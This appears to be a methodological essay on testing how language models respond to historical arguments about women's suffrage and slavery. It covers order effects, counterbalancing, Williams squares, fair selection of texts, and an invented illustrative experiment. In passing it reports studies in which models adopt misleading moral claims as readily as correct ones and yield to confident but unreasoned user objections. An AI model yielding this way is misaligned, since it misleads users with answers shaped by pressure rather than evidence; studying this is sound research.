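Given the same lists of traits, GPT-4o showed primacy when it chose between candidates and recency when it rated them separately. Most of GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings were ties, so the five-point scale may have hidden small differences. These are early 2025 models, but GPT-4o's reversal is still a good reason to measure order effects with the exact question the main experiment uses.

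Newer models also differ in how order affects them. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested the same piece of evidence at four positions in a ten-item context, with neutral text as the other nine items. Qwen3 moved further when the evidence came first, Claude Opus 5 moved further when it came later, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect. Ibis0 showed primacy when it answered without written reasoning and the reverse when it reasoned first. The strongest primacy came from a classifier version of Ibis0, the only model tested that didn't state its probability in words. Researchers won't ask a period-trained base model to state a probability either, but one classifier is weak evidence of what such a model would do.

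The neutral filler makes this design worth copying. With only two opposing texts, moving one also moves the other, so a researcher cannot tell which move caused a change. When a single suffragist speech is placed among passages on drainage and the currency, with no opposing text, any change when it moves must come from its position or from the text around it. The filler has to stay in the same order throughout.

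Two further studies suggest that sensitivity to order extends beyond choices between documents. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model the same observations for an optimisation problem in different orders and compared it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose final estimate depends only on which observations it has. The language model could reach different conclusions depending on the order. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), a model playing a paediatrician consulted a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a rheumatologist, and its confidence in its beliefs depended on the order of the consultations. This is closer to a debate, but unlike in a fixed transcript, each conversation could also change what the model said in the next one.

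### Chronological order or counterbalancing

The obvious order for historical texts is the one in which they appeared. It keeps replies after the texts they answer, so a model reading Mill has not already seen Stephen's later book. But it confounds content with position. If Mill always comes first and Stephen always comes last, a low final score could mean that Stephen had the better argument, or only that his text was closer to the question. More runs in the same order would not distinguish between these explanations.

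Chronological order can also affect the date the model treats as the present, because a text's style can shift that date, as Breen found with talkie. The latest text always comes right before the question, so the period it suggests may have more influence than the periods of the earlier texts. If support rises after a series running from 1869 to 1912, the cause could be the arguments, the last speaker or the style of the 1912 text.

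Counterbalancing means running the same texts in several planned orders so that no text always has the same position. For pairs of texts, this means showing each pair in both orders and averaging the scores. Half the contexts then reverse the historical order, but this matters less than it might seem for texts that stand on their own, because many readers of the time did not read in order of publication either. Someone born in 1885 could easily have read Stephen's book before Mill's, or read both in a library in 1913 with Creighton's rejoinder in a bound volume beside them.

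Reversing the order usually doesn't make sense for direct replies, because they are meant to be read after the article they answer. A researcher can instead balance the order across exchanges, with the reformer speaking second in half of them and the opponent in the other half. The reformer spoke second when Gerrit Smith answered Smylie and when Fawcett answered Ward, and the opponent did when Stringfellow answered Galusha and when Stephen answered Mill. This method needs many exchanges, because writers such as Fawcett and Stephen differ in much more than which side they took. With only four, one unusually good reply could look like an order effect.

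It is best to use both counterbalanced pairs of independent texts and chronological exchanges. The main estimate should come from the pairs, because only they separate a text's effect from the effect of its position. The exchanges can then show what happens to an argument in the form the controversy took, and the order effect measured in the pairs can indicate how much position may have contributed.

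### Who speaks first and last

An exchange of three texts cannot give both sides equal positions. In the *Nineteenth Century* exchange, Ward came first and Creighton last, and they were on the same side, so either primacy or recency would benefit that side. The suffragists, in the middle, would benefit only if the model gave the middle extra weight, and the models that Laban's team tested in long conversations gave it less.

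No convention settles who should have the last word. In American trials, the side with the burden of proof usually opens and closes, which would favour the reformers if they have to justify a change in the law. The editor of a monthly magazine may print whatever arrives next. The research question is a better guide, because the two orders test different things and the result of one can't replace the result of the other. Ending with the opponent tests how much of an argument's effect survives a reply, while ending with the reformer tests whether the reformer can recover from an objection.

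The final text also comes directly before the question, where the model is most likely to continue in the same voice. A neutral passage of perhaps 100 words could separate the two. If the score moves back toward the baseline with the passage in place, part of the original shift probably came from the final text being next to the question. The passage has to be identical in both orders, and it leaves less room for the arguments in talkie's small context window.

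### An order index to report beside the shift

Researchers need a standard number for the size of the order effect. For a pair of opposing texts, a simple one is:

order index = stance score with the reform argument last − stance score with it first

A positive index means recency and a negative one means primacy. In the belief-adjustment example, the index is 0.51 − 0.35 = +0.16. The counterbalanced shift is the average of the two final scores minus the baseline, or 0.43 − 0.30 = +0.13.

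The average shift and the index together show whether the conclusion depends on the order of the texts. The shift for each order is the average shift plus or minus half the index, here 0.13 ± 0.08, so the pair raises support whichever text comes first. If the index is more than twice the average shift in absolute value, the two orders move the model in opposite directions, and any report that the pair moved it toward or away from reform should state the order.

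A study with several pairs should report both the average index and the average of its absolute values. If four pairs have indices of +0.16, −0.14, +0.10 and −0.12, the ordinary average is zero, as if order had no effect, but the average absolute value is 0.13, as large as the shift in the example. GPT-5-nano's verdicts suggest that such cancellation can occur. Because the absolute average can't be negative, even trivial sensitivity to the prompt will push it above zero. Swapping two irrelevant texts of the same length, such as the passages on drainage and the currency, measures how large the absolute average is when there is no argument to respond to.

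As with the shift, the study should average each index over both wordings of the question and report it in log-odds as well as raw support. It should also print the full template, given how much Fitch's position effect changed with the labels and wording.

A model that ignored both texts would score exactly zero on the index, so a low score does not show that a model reads arguments well. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their small Gemma model by rewarding it for good moral arguments. After training, its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas flipped with the order of the options in 6.6 percent of cases, down from 14.3 percent. But its moral judgment did not improve. It sided with the person telling the story almost as often as before (44.0 percent against 45.3), and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. The earlier section's test, which swaps a relevant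 rebuttal for an irrelevant one, is still needed to find out whether a steady score reflects what the texts argue.

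## What makes the contest fair

Counterbalancing the order removes the advantage of speaking last, but it does not correct for texts that represent one side badly. If every pair sets Mill against the rudest pages of Almroth Wright, the suffragists will probably do well in either order. The researcher has to decide which texts each side gets and how many words to use from them. There are at least four defensible rules for this, and they lead to different selections.

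### Four standards and one suffrage example

The simplest rule is to give each side the same number of words. Anyone can check this with a word count, and it rules out length as the explanation for a shift. The researcher also doesn't have to decide in advance how much space each side deserves.

Another rule is to give each side the share of space it had in what people read at the time. If newspaper readers in 1889 saw three columns against women's suffrage for every column in favour, an experiment that gives the suffragist's argument half the space measures its effect under conditions those readers seldom encountered.

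A researcher might instead use the strongest text on each side, regardless of its length or fame. The average pamphlet on any subject is poor, so an argument that beats one has not been shown to be strong.

Point-by-point matching takes a single argument and looks for the text that answers it. Without matching, a low score after the model reads both texts could mean either that the reply succeeded or that the opponent just changed the subject.

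Suppose a researcher can fit 2,000 words in TypewriterLM's context and asks the model whether women should have the parliamentary vote. The three-to-one ratio in the table is invented.

| Standard | For women's votes | Against | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 1,000 words of Fawcett's article of July 1889 | 1,000 words of Ward's Appeal | One excerpt may be much better than the other |
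| Readers' proportions, at three to one against | 500 words of Fawcett's article | 1,500 words from Ward's Appeal and Creighton's rejoinder | Another reader of 1889 would have met a different ratio |
| Strongest text | Mill's argument that women need the vote to protect themselves | The argument that nobody could enforce a law that most men opposed | Neither text answers the other |
| Matched replies | Mill's argument, then a suffragist's account of the property laws that Parliament had left in place | Bright's claim that men's votes already protected women | The contest leaves out force and separate spheres |

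The choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose the 2,000 words hold eight excerpts of 250 words, each excerpt moves the model by 0.4 in log-odds toward its own side, and the model starts at a probability of 0.30. It ends where it began if each side has four excerpts, but falls to 0.08 if six are against and two in favour, even though the suffragists' excerpts are as persuasive as their opponents'.

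Copying the proportions readers saw is also difficult because different readers saw different mixes of arguments. A subscriber to the *Women's Suffrage Journal* read mostly suffragist arguments. Someone who read the *Nineteenth Century* throughout the summer of 1889 saw two articles on each side, while someone who bought only the June issue saw only Ward's. The researcher has to specify which reader's mix the texts copy.

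The other rules are easier to combine. A researcher can choose an argument, find the strongest text that answers it, and cut both to the same length. If the opponents' best argument doesn't answer the chosen one, as the enforcement argument doesn't answer the self-protection argument, the researcher needs to run a separate contest for it with a matching suffragist reply.

### Mill on hearing the other side

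Even a strong text represents its side unfairly if the researcher cuts out its best points. In *On Liberty* (1859), published ten years before *The Subjection of Women*, Mill praised people who state their opponents' opinions honestly and keep back nothing that counts in the opponents' favour.

The second chapter of *On Liberty* also contains the classic defence of the strongest-text rule. Mill argued that people who cannot refute the other side's reasons, or do not even know them, have no ground for preferring either opinion. He thought they must hear those reasons from believers "who defend them in earnest, and do their very utmost for them", and that hearing them from their own teachers, along with the teachers' refutations, is not enough.

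Gerrit Smith's letter to Smylie and Stringfellow's essay answering Galusha are convenient sources of paired arguments, but they fit poorly with Mill's rule because each presents one side's argument through its opponent. A researcher who accepts the rule should use them only to find out which claims met which replies, then take the claims from Smylie's and Galusha's own publications where those survive.

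Mill's chapter also supports matching. He estimated that in morals and politics, three-quarters of the arguments for any disputed opinion consist of explaining away whatever seems to favour a different one. If that is roughly right, a reform text loses much of its purpose when the reader has not seen the view it attacks.

He thought students of mathematics needed no opponent, because all the argument is on one side. But if an important truth had no opponents, he wanted its defenders to imagine some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could invent. Ward and Stringfellow meant what they wrote, and their texts survive, so having a modern model invent an opponent is justified only for a point that no contemporary answered.

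Mill also argued that people with unpopular opinions get a hearing only if they moderate their language carefully, while defenders of the prevailing view can be abusive with little consequence. If he was right, a researcher who keeps only courteous texts will discard more of the prevailing side's ordinary writing than of the reformers'. That is acceptable in a test of arguments, but an experiment meant to reproduce what readers at the time encountered would have to keep some of the abuse.

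### A procedure for choosing the texts

The political scientist James Fishkin developed a practical way to prepare balanced texts for what he calls deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of people answers a survey, reads briefing materials, spends a weekend discussing the issue and questioning competing experts, and then answers the survey again. An advisory committee whose members hold different views on the issue prepares the materials (Fishkin 2018), which lay out the arguments for and against each proposal (Fishkin and Luskin, *The Academic debate*). The organisers also publish the materials (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *What is Deliberative Polling®?*), so outsiders can check their balance.

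When people who disagree share the drafting, neither side has to trust the other's idea of its best case. No anti-suffragists from 1889 are alive to recruit, so the nearest substitute is probably a historian who has spent years reading them. That historian could propose the opponents' texts, a historian of the suffrage campaign could propose the reformers', and each could object to the other's cuts. Both historians would still share the modern view that the reformers were right, so they should give extra weight to choices the campaigns made themselves, such as the articles each reprinted as leaflets or recommended to its speakers.

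Deliberative polls are less useful for judging whether balanced texts change minds. The early ones tested the combined effect of the briefing, the discussions and the casual talk beforehand, so nobody could tell how much of any change in opinion came from the reading.

### What readers could not read

Abolitionists and slaveholders never had equal space. In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society began mailing antislavery papers to ministers, legislators, businessmen and judges across the country. It sent over a million pieces in ten months, according to Philanthropy Roundtable.

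In an excerpt that accompanies the Zinn Education Project's *Abolitionist Literature Removed from Post Office and Burned*, the historian Susan Wyly-Jones describes how a group called the Lynch Men forced a window of the post office in Charleston, South Carolina, on the night of 29 July. They left the ordinary mail and took the sack of abolitionist papers. The next evening they burned the papers in front of nearly 2,000 people, about a seventh of the city's white population. White Southerners held more than 150 anti-abolition meetings between August and December.

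Charleston's postmaster, Alfred Huger, kept later deliveries locked in his office, and New York's postmaster promised to send no more until he heard from Washington. The Postmaster General, Amos Kendall, admitted he had no legal authority to exclude the papers, but he would not order Huger to deliver them, as USPS's *Amos Kendall* (2025) recounts. "I cannot sanction, and will not condemn the steps you have taken," Kendall wrote.

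In May 1836 the House of Representatives also began automatically setting aside every petition about slavery, under what became known as the gag rule. In 1837–38, abolitionists sent more than 130,000 petitions to end slavery in Washington, DC, according to the National Archives' *Struggles over Slavery*. The House did not read these petitions aloud, refer them to a committee or print them, according to DocsTeach. From 1840 it refused to accept any at all, and it dropped the rule in 1844. The refusal to print still affects period-trained models because they learn mostly from printed text, so a petition that survives in an archive can be missing from their training data.

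Charleston's postmaster was keeping abolitionist writing from his customers, but proslavery writing travelled north more easily. William Lloyd Garrison even reprinted it in *The Liberator*, the antislavery newspaper he edited in Boston. In January 1834 he gave the top left of the front page to a column of his opponents' writing, called "Refuge of Oppression". His announcement, which appears in The Liberator Files' *Purpose of "The Liberator"*, promised the "choicest specimens", generally without comment, so his readers could read slavery's defenders in their own words.

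The "Refuge of Oppression" column in *The Liberator* offers short, dated proslavery texts, but Garrison chose them to make slavery's defenders look bad. His stated purpose was to show "how ridiculous, false and malignant" their doctrines were, as When and Where in Boston's *Refuge of Oppression column first appears in The Liberator* records. Even if he copied every piece accurately, a researcher who relied on the column would be letting an abolitionist choose slavery's advocates.

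### Copying the inequality or correcting it

A researcher could reproduce this censorship by showing a model many proslavery texts and almost nothing from the other side. This would resemble what a white reader in Charleston saw in 1836, and it might help to explain opinion there. But it would reveal little about how persuasive the abolitionists' arguments were, because the model would have seen almost none of them.

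The training text already reflects much of the period's inequality. A model learns about the period from text that lacks unprinted petitions and includes one-sided Southern newspapers. Repeating that imbalance in the context would count it twice, and a rebuttal that restates the default view can have the same effect.

The main experiment should therefore correct the inequality by giving both sides a proper hearing. A second condition using period proportions is worthwhile if the researcher can document them for a particular kind of reader. This is difficult, because print runs do not show what people read. The Society's million pieces presumably include those burned in Charleston. *The Liberator* had a circulation of only about 3,000, and African Americans made up three-quarters of its subscribers in 1834, according to Abolition Seminar. Most white Northerners who had heard of the paper had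 probably never read it.

### Hindsight in the choice of texts

Later generations have already partly selected the texts that are easy to find. Publishers have more reason to reprint the tracts of a movement that won, and libraries have more reason to digitise texts that people ask for. Mill's *The Subjection of Women* is far easier to find today than Creighton's rejoinder. A researcher who searches online for one text on each side may end up pairing a masterpiece with whatever opposing text happened to survive.

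Modern editors may also choose weak opponents by accident. Unlike Ward, Wright is quotable and absurd, so someone who already finds the case against women's suffrage absurd will easily take Wright as typical of it.

Generalisations about losing sides can have the same effect. In *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah suggests that defenders of a practice headed for condemnation tend to plead tradition, human nature or necessity and to offer no moral counterarguments. This fits David Christy's economic argument for slavery, but not the biblical case that Stringfellow and Fuller made at length. A researcher who used Appiah's pattern as a guide would leave out the biblical case, which was the proslavery argument that gave abolitionists the most trouble.

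One remedy is to choose texts by how often the other side named and answered them at the time. Writers had good reason to answer texts that were winning converts, but they also enjoyed answering weak ones, so the researcher should check sales and reprints too. The letters between Fuller and Wayland do well on both measures.

Blind rating can help the researcher judge the quality of the texts. Raters can always tell which side a text is on, but the researcher can hide its author, its date and the model's scores. Raters should compare texts only within a side, for instance by picking the best of four anti-suffrage excerpts, because they may favor the view they hold when comparing across sides. Two raters are too few, because even trained readers often disagree, as the law graduates in Suttle and Lillis's study did.

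The researcher should also match length, genre and date. A speech and a treatise differ in more than their opinions, and a later text can draw on new facts. Wright, writing in 1913, could cite the militant suffrage campaign, which had not begun when Mill published in 1869. Ward and Fawcett match well on all three. Strict matching shrinks the pool of texts, though, and the best reply to an argument may have appeared twenty years later in a different form. In that case, relaxing the date is better than using a reply that misses the point.

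### When equal space misleads

The main objection to equal space is what critics of journalism call false balance. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff argued that leading American newspapers misrepresented climate science by giving roughly equal attention to the scientific consensus and to those who disputed it. By the same reasoning, giving Weld and Stringfellow 1,000 words each would present slavery as an open question between two respectable opinions.

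A newspaper can have good reason to refuse two views equal space, since readers may take the space a view gets as a sign of how much support it has among experts. An experimenter gives both sides equal space so that length can't explain the result, and can state that purpose when publishing. A much better case can still do better in the same space, because its arguments can move the score further, word for word. But the experimenter should not insist on an equal number of points, since padding the weaker side would hide a real imbalance.

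The objection has more force against claims of fact, such as Stringfellow's assertion that slaves lived better than free labourers. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson answers such claims by pointing out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no comparable number of free workers went south to ask for enslavement. If a researcher paired Stringfellow's assertion with a bare denial of the same length, the question would look like a matter of opinion. Replies to factual claims should include the evidence available at the time, even if that gives one side more words. The researcher can report those contests separately from contests over principle.

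### Testimony without a counterpart

People who had escaped from slavery, such as Frederick Douglass, could describe it from their own experience. No proslavery text is a true counterpart to their accounts. A planter could write that his slaves were contented, but he was describing other people's lives and had money at stake. If the rules require every text to be paired with an opposing text of the same kind, they will exclude the accounts of the people who knew slavery best.

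Few of those witnesses left any writing, partly because some slave states had banned teaching slaves to write. Christopher Brown, a historian of British abolition, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it is hard to recover the lives of people who left no papers, and even harder for enslaved men and women. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says the abolitionists he studied never really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves. A white abolitionist's tract is therefore a poor substitute for testimony from enslaved people.

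The most practical answer is to test testimony as a separate condition. A researcher could show the model a passage from Frederick Douglass alone, then the same passage with a planter's account. A control passage about a shipwreck, equally vivid and also in the first person, would show how much of the shift in the model's answers comes from the storytelling.

Proslavery newspapers also preserve some of the missing evidence. Anderson treats every act of resistance as a declaration by the slave that "I don't accept this regime", and owners regularly advertised rewards for runaways. A page of these notices therefore records many such declarations, and a defender of slavery could hardly dismiss it as abolitionist propaganda, because slave owners wrote it. But the notices don't replace the accounts that people had no chance to write, so an experiment limited to surviving texts will probably understate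 the case against slavery.

### If the arguments were already old

These precautions would matter less for understanding history if something other than argument changed people's minds. Appiah's book *The Honor Code* examines how duelling ended in Britain, footbinding in China, and the slave trade and slavery in the British Empire. The Barnes & Noble Review's article on the book quotes his finding that the arguments against each practice "were well known" long before it ended. He argues that the practices ended because people's sense of honour changed. British workers, for example, came to feel that slavery dishonoured all labour, including their own.

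A critic in The New York Review of Books replied that Appiah underestimates how much the moral arguments changed. The review also points out that large numbers of Britons, French and Americans first encountered antislavery arguments in the late 18th century. This weakens any inference from an argument's age, because a case against slavery could be centuries old and still be new to almost everyone in a position to act on it. Exposure to the arguments may therefore have made a difference.

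Anderson (2015) is more pessimistic about argument. She holds in *Moral bias and corrective practices* that traditional philosophical arguments, including the golden rule, were largely ineffective in the American controversy over slavery. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, she says that slaveholders' bias limited what debate could achieve. She gives more credit to contention, her term for protest and resistance that stop the powerful from carrying on as usual. Her account rests mainly on the United States and may fit Britain less well, where Parliament ended colonial slavery by law after a huge petition campaign. But petitions are also a form of contention, so the British case does not clearly count against her.

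She also thinks people should trust simulated deliberation, such as reasoning about an imagined case, less than real deliberation. Her example is the 18th-century French philosopher Condorcet, who wanted equal rights for women at once but was willing to leave most slaves in bondage for decades. A model reading Weld is even further from real deliberation than Condorcet was, because no decision follows from its answer.

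Brown stresses the gap between holding a view and acting on it. Many people in 18th-century Britain were horrified by what they learned about the slave trade but did nothing. He argues that the American Revolution made a movement possible because it divided the political elite, and each side found it useful to blame the other for slavery. He told 80,000 Hours that ideals alone "were not enough", because the change also had to seem useful to important people.

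Yet Brown gives arguments some of the credit. An old legal defence of slavery held that slaves were captives from a just war whose owners had spared their lives. By the middle of the 18th century, this seemed ridiculous, and he calls its collapse "a big piece of the change".

If Appiah, Anderson and Brown are even partly right, the reformers need not win a fair contest. A model might read well-matched excerpts from Weld and Stringfellow and keep its original view, as many readers of the time presumably did. That would not prove the selection unfair, and a researcher who kept replacing texts until abolition won would be choosing the result in advance.

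Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging whether a change in a society's norms was progress by examining the process that produced it, for example by asking whether it reduced bias. This avoids assuming the answer. An experimenter can likewise defend the choice of texts by pointing to the committee, the ratings and the matching, and can fix that choice before anyone sees a score.

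A stance score measures agreement, so a win for the reformers would not show that their arguments lead people to act. Brown's history describes many people who agreed and did nothing. A win would also not refute Anderson, who blames slaveholders' interests for the failure of good arguments. A model has no such interests to protect, although slaveholders wrote some of its training text.

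## An experiment that would compare the formats

Once a researcher has chosen fair texts, a single experiment can test every format. The illustrative design below uses women's suffrage as the topic and the base version of TypewriterLM as the model. Nobody has run this experiment, and all the results are invented.

The experiment uses six reform arguments, each with a contemporary rebuttal. The arguments are that women need the vote to protect themselves, that men cannot represent women because the sexes differ, that women pay taxes, that women's silence does not prove they are content, that New Zealand has come to no harm, and that the parties already rely on women as canvassers. Each excerpt is 250 words, so six fit easily in the model's context window.

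| Condition | Text before the question | Contexts |
|---|---|---|
| No text | Nothing | 1 |
| Unrelated period text | One to six passages on drainage, the currency and similar subjects | 6 |
| Single text | One reform argument, or one rebuttal | 12 |
| Reform series | Two to six reform arguments, in six planned orders | 30 |
| Opposing series | Two to six rebuttals, in the same orders | 30 |
| Pair, reform first | An argument, then its rebuttal | 6 |
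| Pair, reform last | The rebuttal, then the argument | 6 |
| Replayed debate | An excerpt from a real debate on the same claim | 6 |

Each debate excerpt has 250 words from each side, in the order the speakers delivered them, so it is as long as the matching pair but includes back-and-forth. The reformer speaks last in three excerpts and the opponent in the other three.

After each context, the researcher reads the model's answers to twelve questions, each asked in a plain and a reversed wording. The questions should differ in substance, asking for example whether widows with property should vote for Parliament, whether wives should, and whether American women should vote for President. Some should be about America because most of TypewriterLM's training text comes from a collection that, Luo and colleagues note, leans toward American publications. A base model may handle unfinished sentences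 better than questions. Yakura and colleagues rewrote old survey questions as sentences with a gap for the verdict, and kept only 12 of about 420 candidates. With 97 contexts and 24 prompts, the experiment takes 2,328 readings.

### Putting six texts in order

Six texts have 720 possible orders (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Rotating them (123456, then 234561, and so on) requires only six sequences and puts every text in every position once. But text 2 comes straight after text 1 in five of those six sequences, so if text 2 does well, the reason may be that text 1 came before it.

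A Williams square avoids this. Williams published the method in 1949, in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*. The version below comes from *The PLAN Procedure*, a page in the manual for SAS statistical software, where the example is a paper mill trying six pulp concentrations one after another.

| Sequence | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
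| A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Every text appears once in each position and directly follows every other text exactly once. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* calls such a design balanced for first-order carryover, which is the effect of the item immediately before. The researcher should assign the numbers to the texts at random. Because each text opens one sequence, the single-text condition also serves as the first step of the growing series.

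Six texts are convenient because an even number of texts needs only one sequence per text. An odd number needs two per text, so five texts would need ten sequences.

The square does not balance the text two places back, which is still in the language model's context. Williams gave larger designs that balance all the earlier texts, but only when the number of texts is a prime or a power of a prime. Seven texts would take 42 sequences. These designs also assume that the earlier texts' effects do not interact, which would be false for arguments that work only together, like Mill's and Thompson's in the earlier example. TypewriterLM is small enough for a researcher to run all 720 orders of six texts on one question as a check.

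### What counts as one observation

The experiment has only six observations on whether reform arguments survive rebuttal, one for each pair of texts, even though it includes 2,328 readings.

Biologists who play recorded calls to wild primates face the same problem. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to such experiments, points out that testing one animal 20 times with each of two calls gives a sample size of one. Testing 40 animals with the same two recordings supports conclusions only about those recordings, not about the kinds of call they represent. In our case, TypewriterLM corresponds to the one animal and the six pairs correspond to the recordings. Brain-imaging researchers call the second mistake, generalizing beyond the stimuli tested, the "stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* recommends a statistical model that treats both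 the participants and the stimuli as samples from larger populations.

Repeated sampling from the model does not help much either. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the uncertainty in a model's average score into differences between questions and randomness in the answers to each question. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong questions of evenly spread difficulty, asking each question repeatedly can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. Reading the answer's probability directly removes the same two-thirds without repeated sampling. The remaining third shrinks only if the researcher adds questions.

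Questions that share a text also tend to give similar results. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, the usual measure of an average's uncertainty.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the term "pseudoreplication" for the error of treating dependent responses as independent. Lin recommends averaging within each unit when only the average matters, or a model with crossed random effects when the items also differ in ways that matter. In the suffrage experiment, the crossed factors are texts and questions. The calculations below use the simpler method, averaging each context over all 24 prompts.

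### The four contrasts

Let L stand for the log-odds of support after a given context. The experiment needs four numbers:

one-sided shift = L(reform alone) − L(unrelated text)

two-sided shift = [L(reform first) + L(reform last)] / 2 − L(unrelated text)

difference = one-sided shift − two-sided shift

order index = L(reform last) − L(reform first)

Each shift is the change from the model's score after unrelated text of the same length, which controls for length and period style. In this example, that score is −0.80 (a probability of 0.31) after either one or two unrelated passages.

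| Argument | Reform alone | Rebuttal alone | Reform first | Reform last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | −0.10 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| The sexes differ | −0.20 | −1.30 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| Taxation | −0.30 | −1.40 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| Women's silence | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.80 | −0.60 |
| New Zealand | 0.00 | −1.10 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Canvassing | −0.10 | −1.00 | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| Average | −0.20 | −1.20 | −0.70 | −0.40 |

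The contrasts follow from the bottom row. The intervals come from the spread across the six pairs.

| Contrast | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided shift | −0.20 + 0.80 | +0.60 | 0.41 to 0.79 |
| Two-sided shift | (−0.70 − 0.40) / 2 + 0.80 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| Difference | 0.60 − 0.25 | +0.35 | 0.24 to 0.46 |
| Order index | −0.40 + 0.70 | +0.30 | 0.19 to 0.41 |

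A reform argument alone raises the model's probability from 0.31 to 0.45, while the same argument with its rebuttal raises it to about 0.37. Measured on the score, the rebuttals reduced the arguments' effect by 0.35. Presented alone, they lowered the score by 0.40, from −0.80 to −1.20. The rebuttals had about the same effect with or without an argument to answer, which suggests that this imaginary model adds up the two sides without treating one as a reply to the other.

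The invented shifts are large. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, which also measured changes in log-odds, sixteen pieces of scientific evidence moved the most responsive model by about 1.0 toward the truth and Claude Opus 5 by about 0.3. Real shifts from one 250-word excerpt might be much smaller and need more pairs to detect.

Subtracting pair by pair, so that each argument is compared with itself, gives the difference a standard error of 0.043. The standard error would be 0.099 if the two shifts came from unrelated sets of texts. Treating all 144 combinations of pair and prompt as independent would greatly overstate the precision. If the 24 prompts gave identical results, the standard error of the two-sided shift would appear to fall from 0.067 to 0.013, even though the extra prompts had added no information.

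Even the honest intervals assume a roughly bell-shaped spread across pairs, which six pairs cannot confirm. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the standard large-sample formula with fewer than a few hundred data points. A sign test doesn't need that assumption. All six two-sided shifts are positive. If each were equally likely to go either way, all six would go in the same direction about 3 percent of the time (2 in 64). With five pairs the figure would be 6 percent, so six is the smallest number that can pass the usual 5 percent threshold, and only if every shift is in the same direction.

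### Why the opposing series has to run

The invented model moves toward whichever side it is shown. Evidence from modern models suggests that real ones may do this more indiscriminately on moral questions than on factual ones. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models questions with two possible answers, one of which a benchmark counted as correct. They then added a note reporting that experts, or most people, favoured either the benchmark's answer (a helpful note) or the other answer (a misleading note). The study collected 972,000 responses across all its conditions.

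With the most strongly worded notes, the models behaved as follows.

| Questions | Helpful note corrects a wrong answer | Misleading note overturns a right answer | Average ratio across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

On factual questions, the models followed good advice more often than bad. On moral questions, they followed both about equally often. Asking them to reason first made them follow both kinds of advice more often, and telling them to judge independently made them follow both less often.

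The moral result is weaker than it looks, because the models' first answers to the moral questions matched the benchmark only 50.3 percent of the time, no better than chance. So the questions they got "right" were probably much like the ones they got "wrong", and even a model with firm views of its own would yield about equally often on both. Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, and the ratio was 0.94. But by their own counts, answers to those questions matched the benchmark only about 51 percent of the time, so the check does not remove the problem.

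The notes also included who favoured an answer but no arguments for it, so the study cannot show whether models distinguish good moral arguments from bad ones. It does show that a model can change its moral answers often without being given a reason. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found something similar when a user disputed a model's answer. A brief, confident objection succeeded 84.5 percent of the time and a fully reasoned one 56.1 percent, although in a separate comparison of reasoned objections, those with more reasoning did better.

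A reform series could therefore raise support simply because it contains many endorsements of reform. The opposing series contains just as many endorsements of the other side. If the reform series moves the model by +0.9 and the opposing series by only −0.3, the reform texts have some advantage, which could come from their reasoning, style or familiarity.

An easy control to add would be the resolutions that suffrage meetings passed, which declared support and often gave no reasons. If six resolutions shift TypewriterLM as much as six arguments of the same length, the content of the arguments probably contributes little.

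### Reading the results

If support rises under every format, including pairs in both orders, the reform arguments keep some of their effect when the model also reads a rebuttal, whether the rebuttal comes first or second. This would be the best result for the reformers, but the model might still be responding to something other than the reasoning, such as a more persuasive style. The earlier test, which swaps in rebuttals that miss the point, would help check this.

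If the model's score moves only when it reads one side alone, each series will shift the score toward its own side, and the pairs will leave it near the unrelated-text score. This could happen because the two cases are equally strong or because the model's answers follow whatever it reads. The same test distinguishes these explanations.

If a model's stance doesn't change after it reads both sides, it may have a settled view or it may not be following the texts. Its responses to single texts help to show which, because a model with a settled view should hardly change its stance after those either. A model that shifts easily after reading one advocate, but not after reading two opposing ones, may be unable to compare them, as Suttle and Lillis suspected of some small judges. After each text, the researcher should also ask the model whether the text's writer would vote for a women's suffrage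 bill. If TypewriterLM cannot answer that, its steady stance score is not evidence of conviction.

"No movement" also needs a definition. Suppose the researcher decides that any two-sided shift smaller than 0.10 in log-odds is too small to matter. If the pairs vary as much as in the example, six of them give an interval that extends 0.17 on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would not rule out a shift large enough to matter. Thirteen pairs would reduce that distance to just under 0.10. Fourteen would be more convenient, because a Williams square needs 26 sequences for thirteen texts but only 14 for fourteen.

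The average shift can be positive in both orders even when individual pairs change sign with the order. In the example, the average is +0.10 with reform first and +0.40 with reform last, but the taxation pair moves the model by −0.10 when the reformer speaks first and +0.30 when the reformer speaks last. If most pairs behave like this, the experiment has measured the effect of the texts' order, and its average shift should not count as a finding about suffrage.

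### Choosing a format

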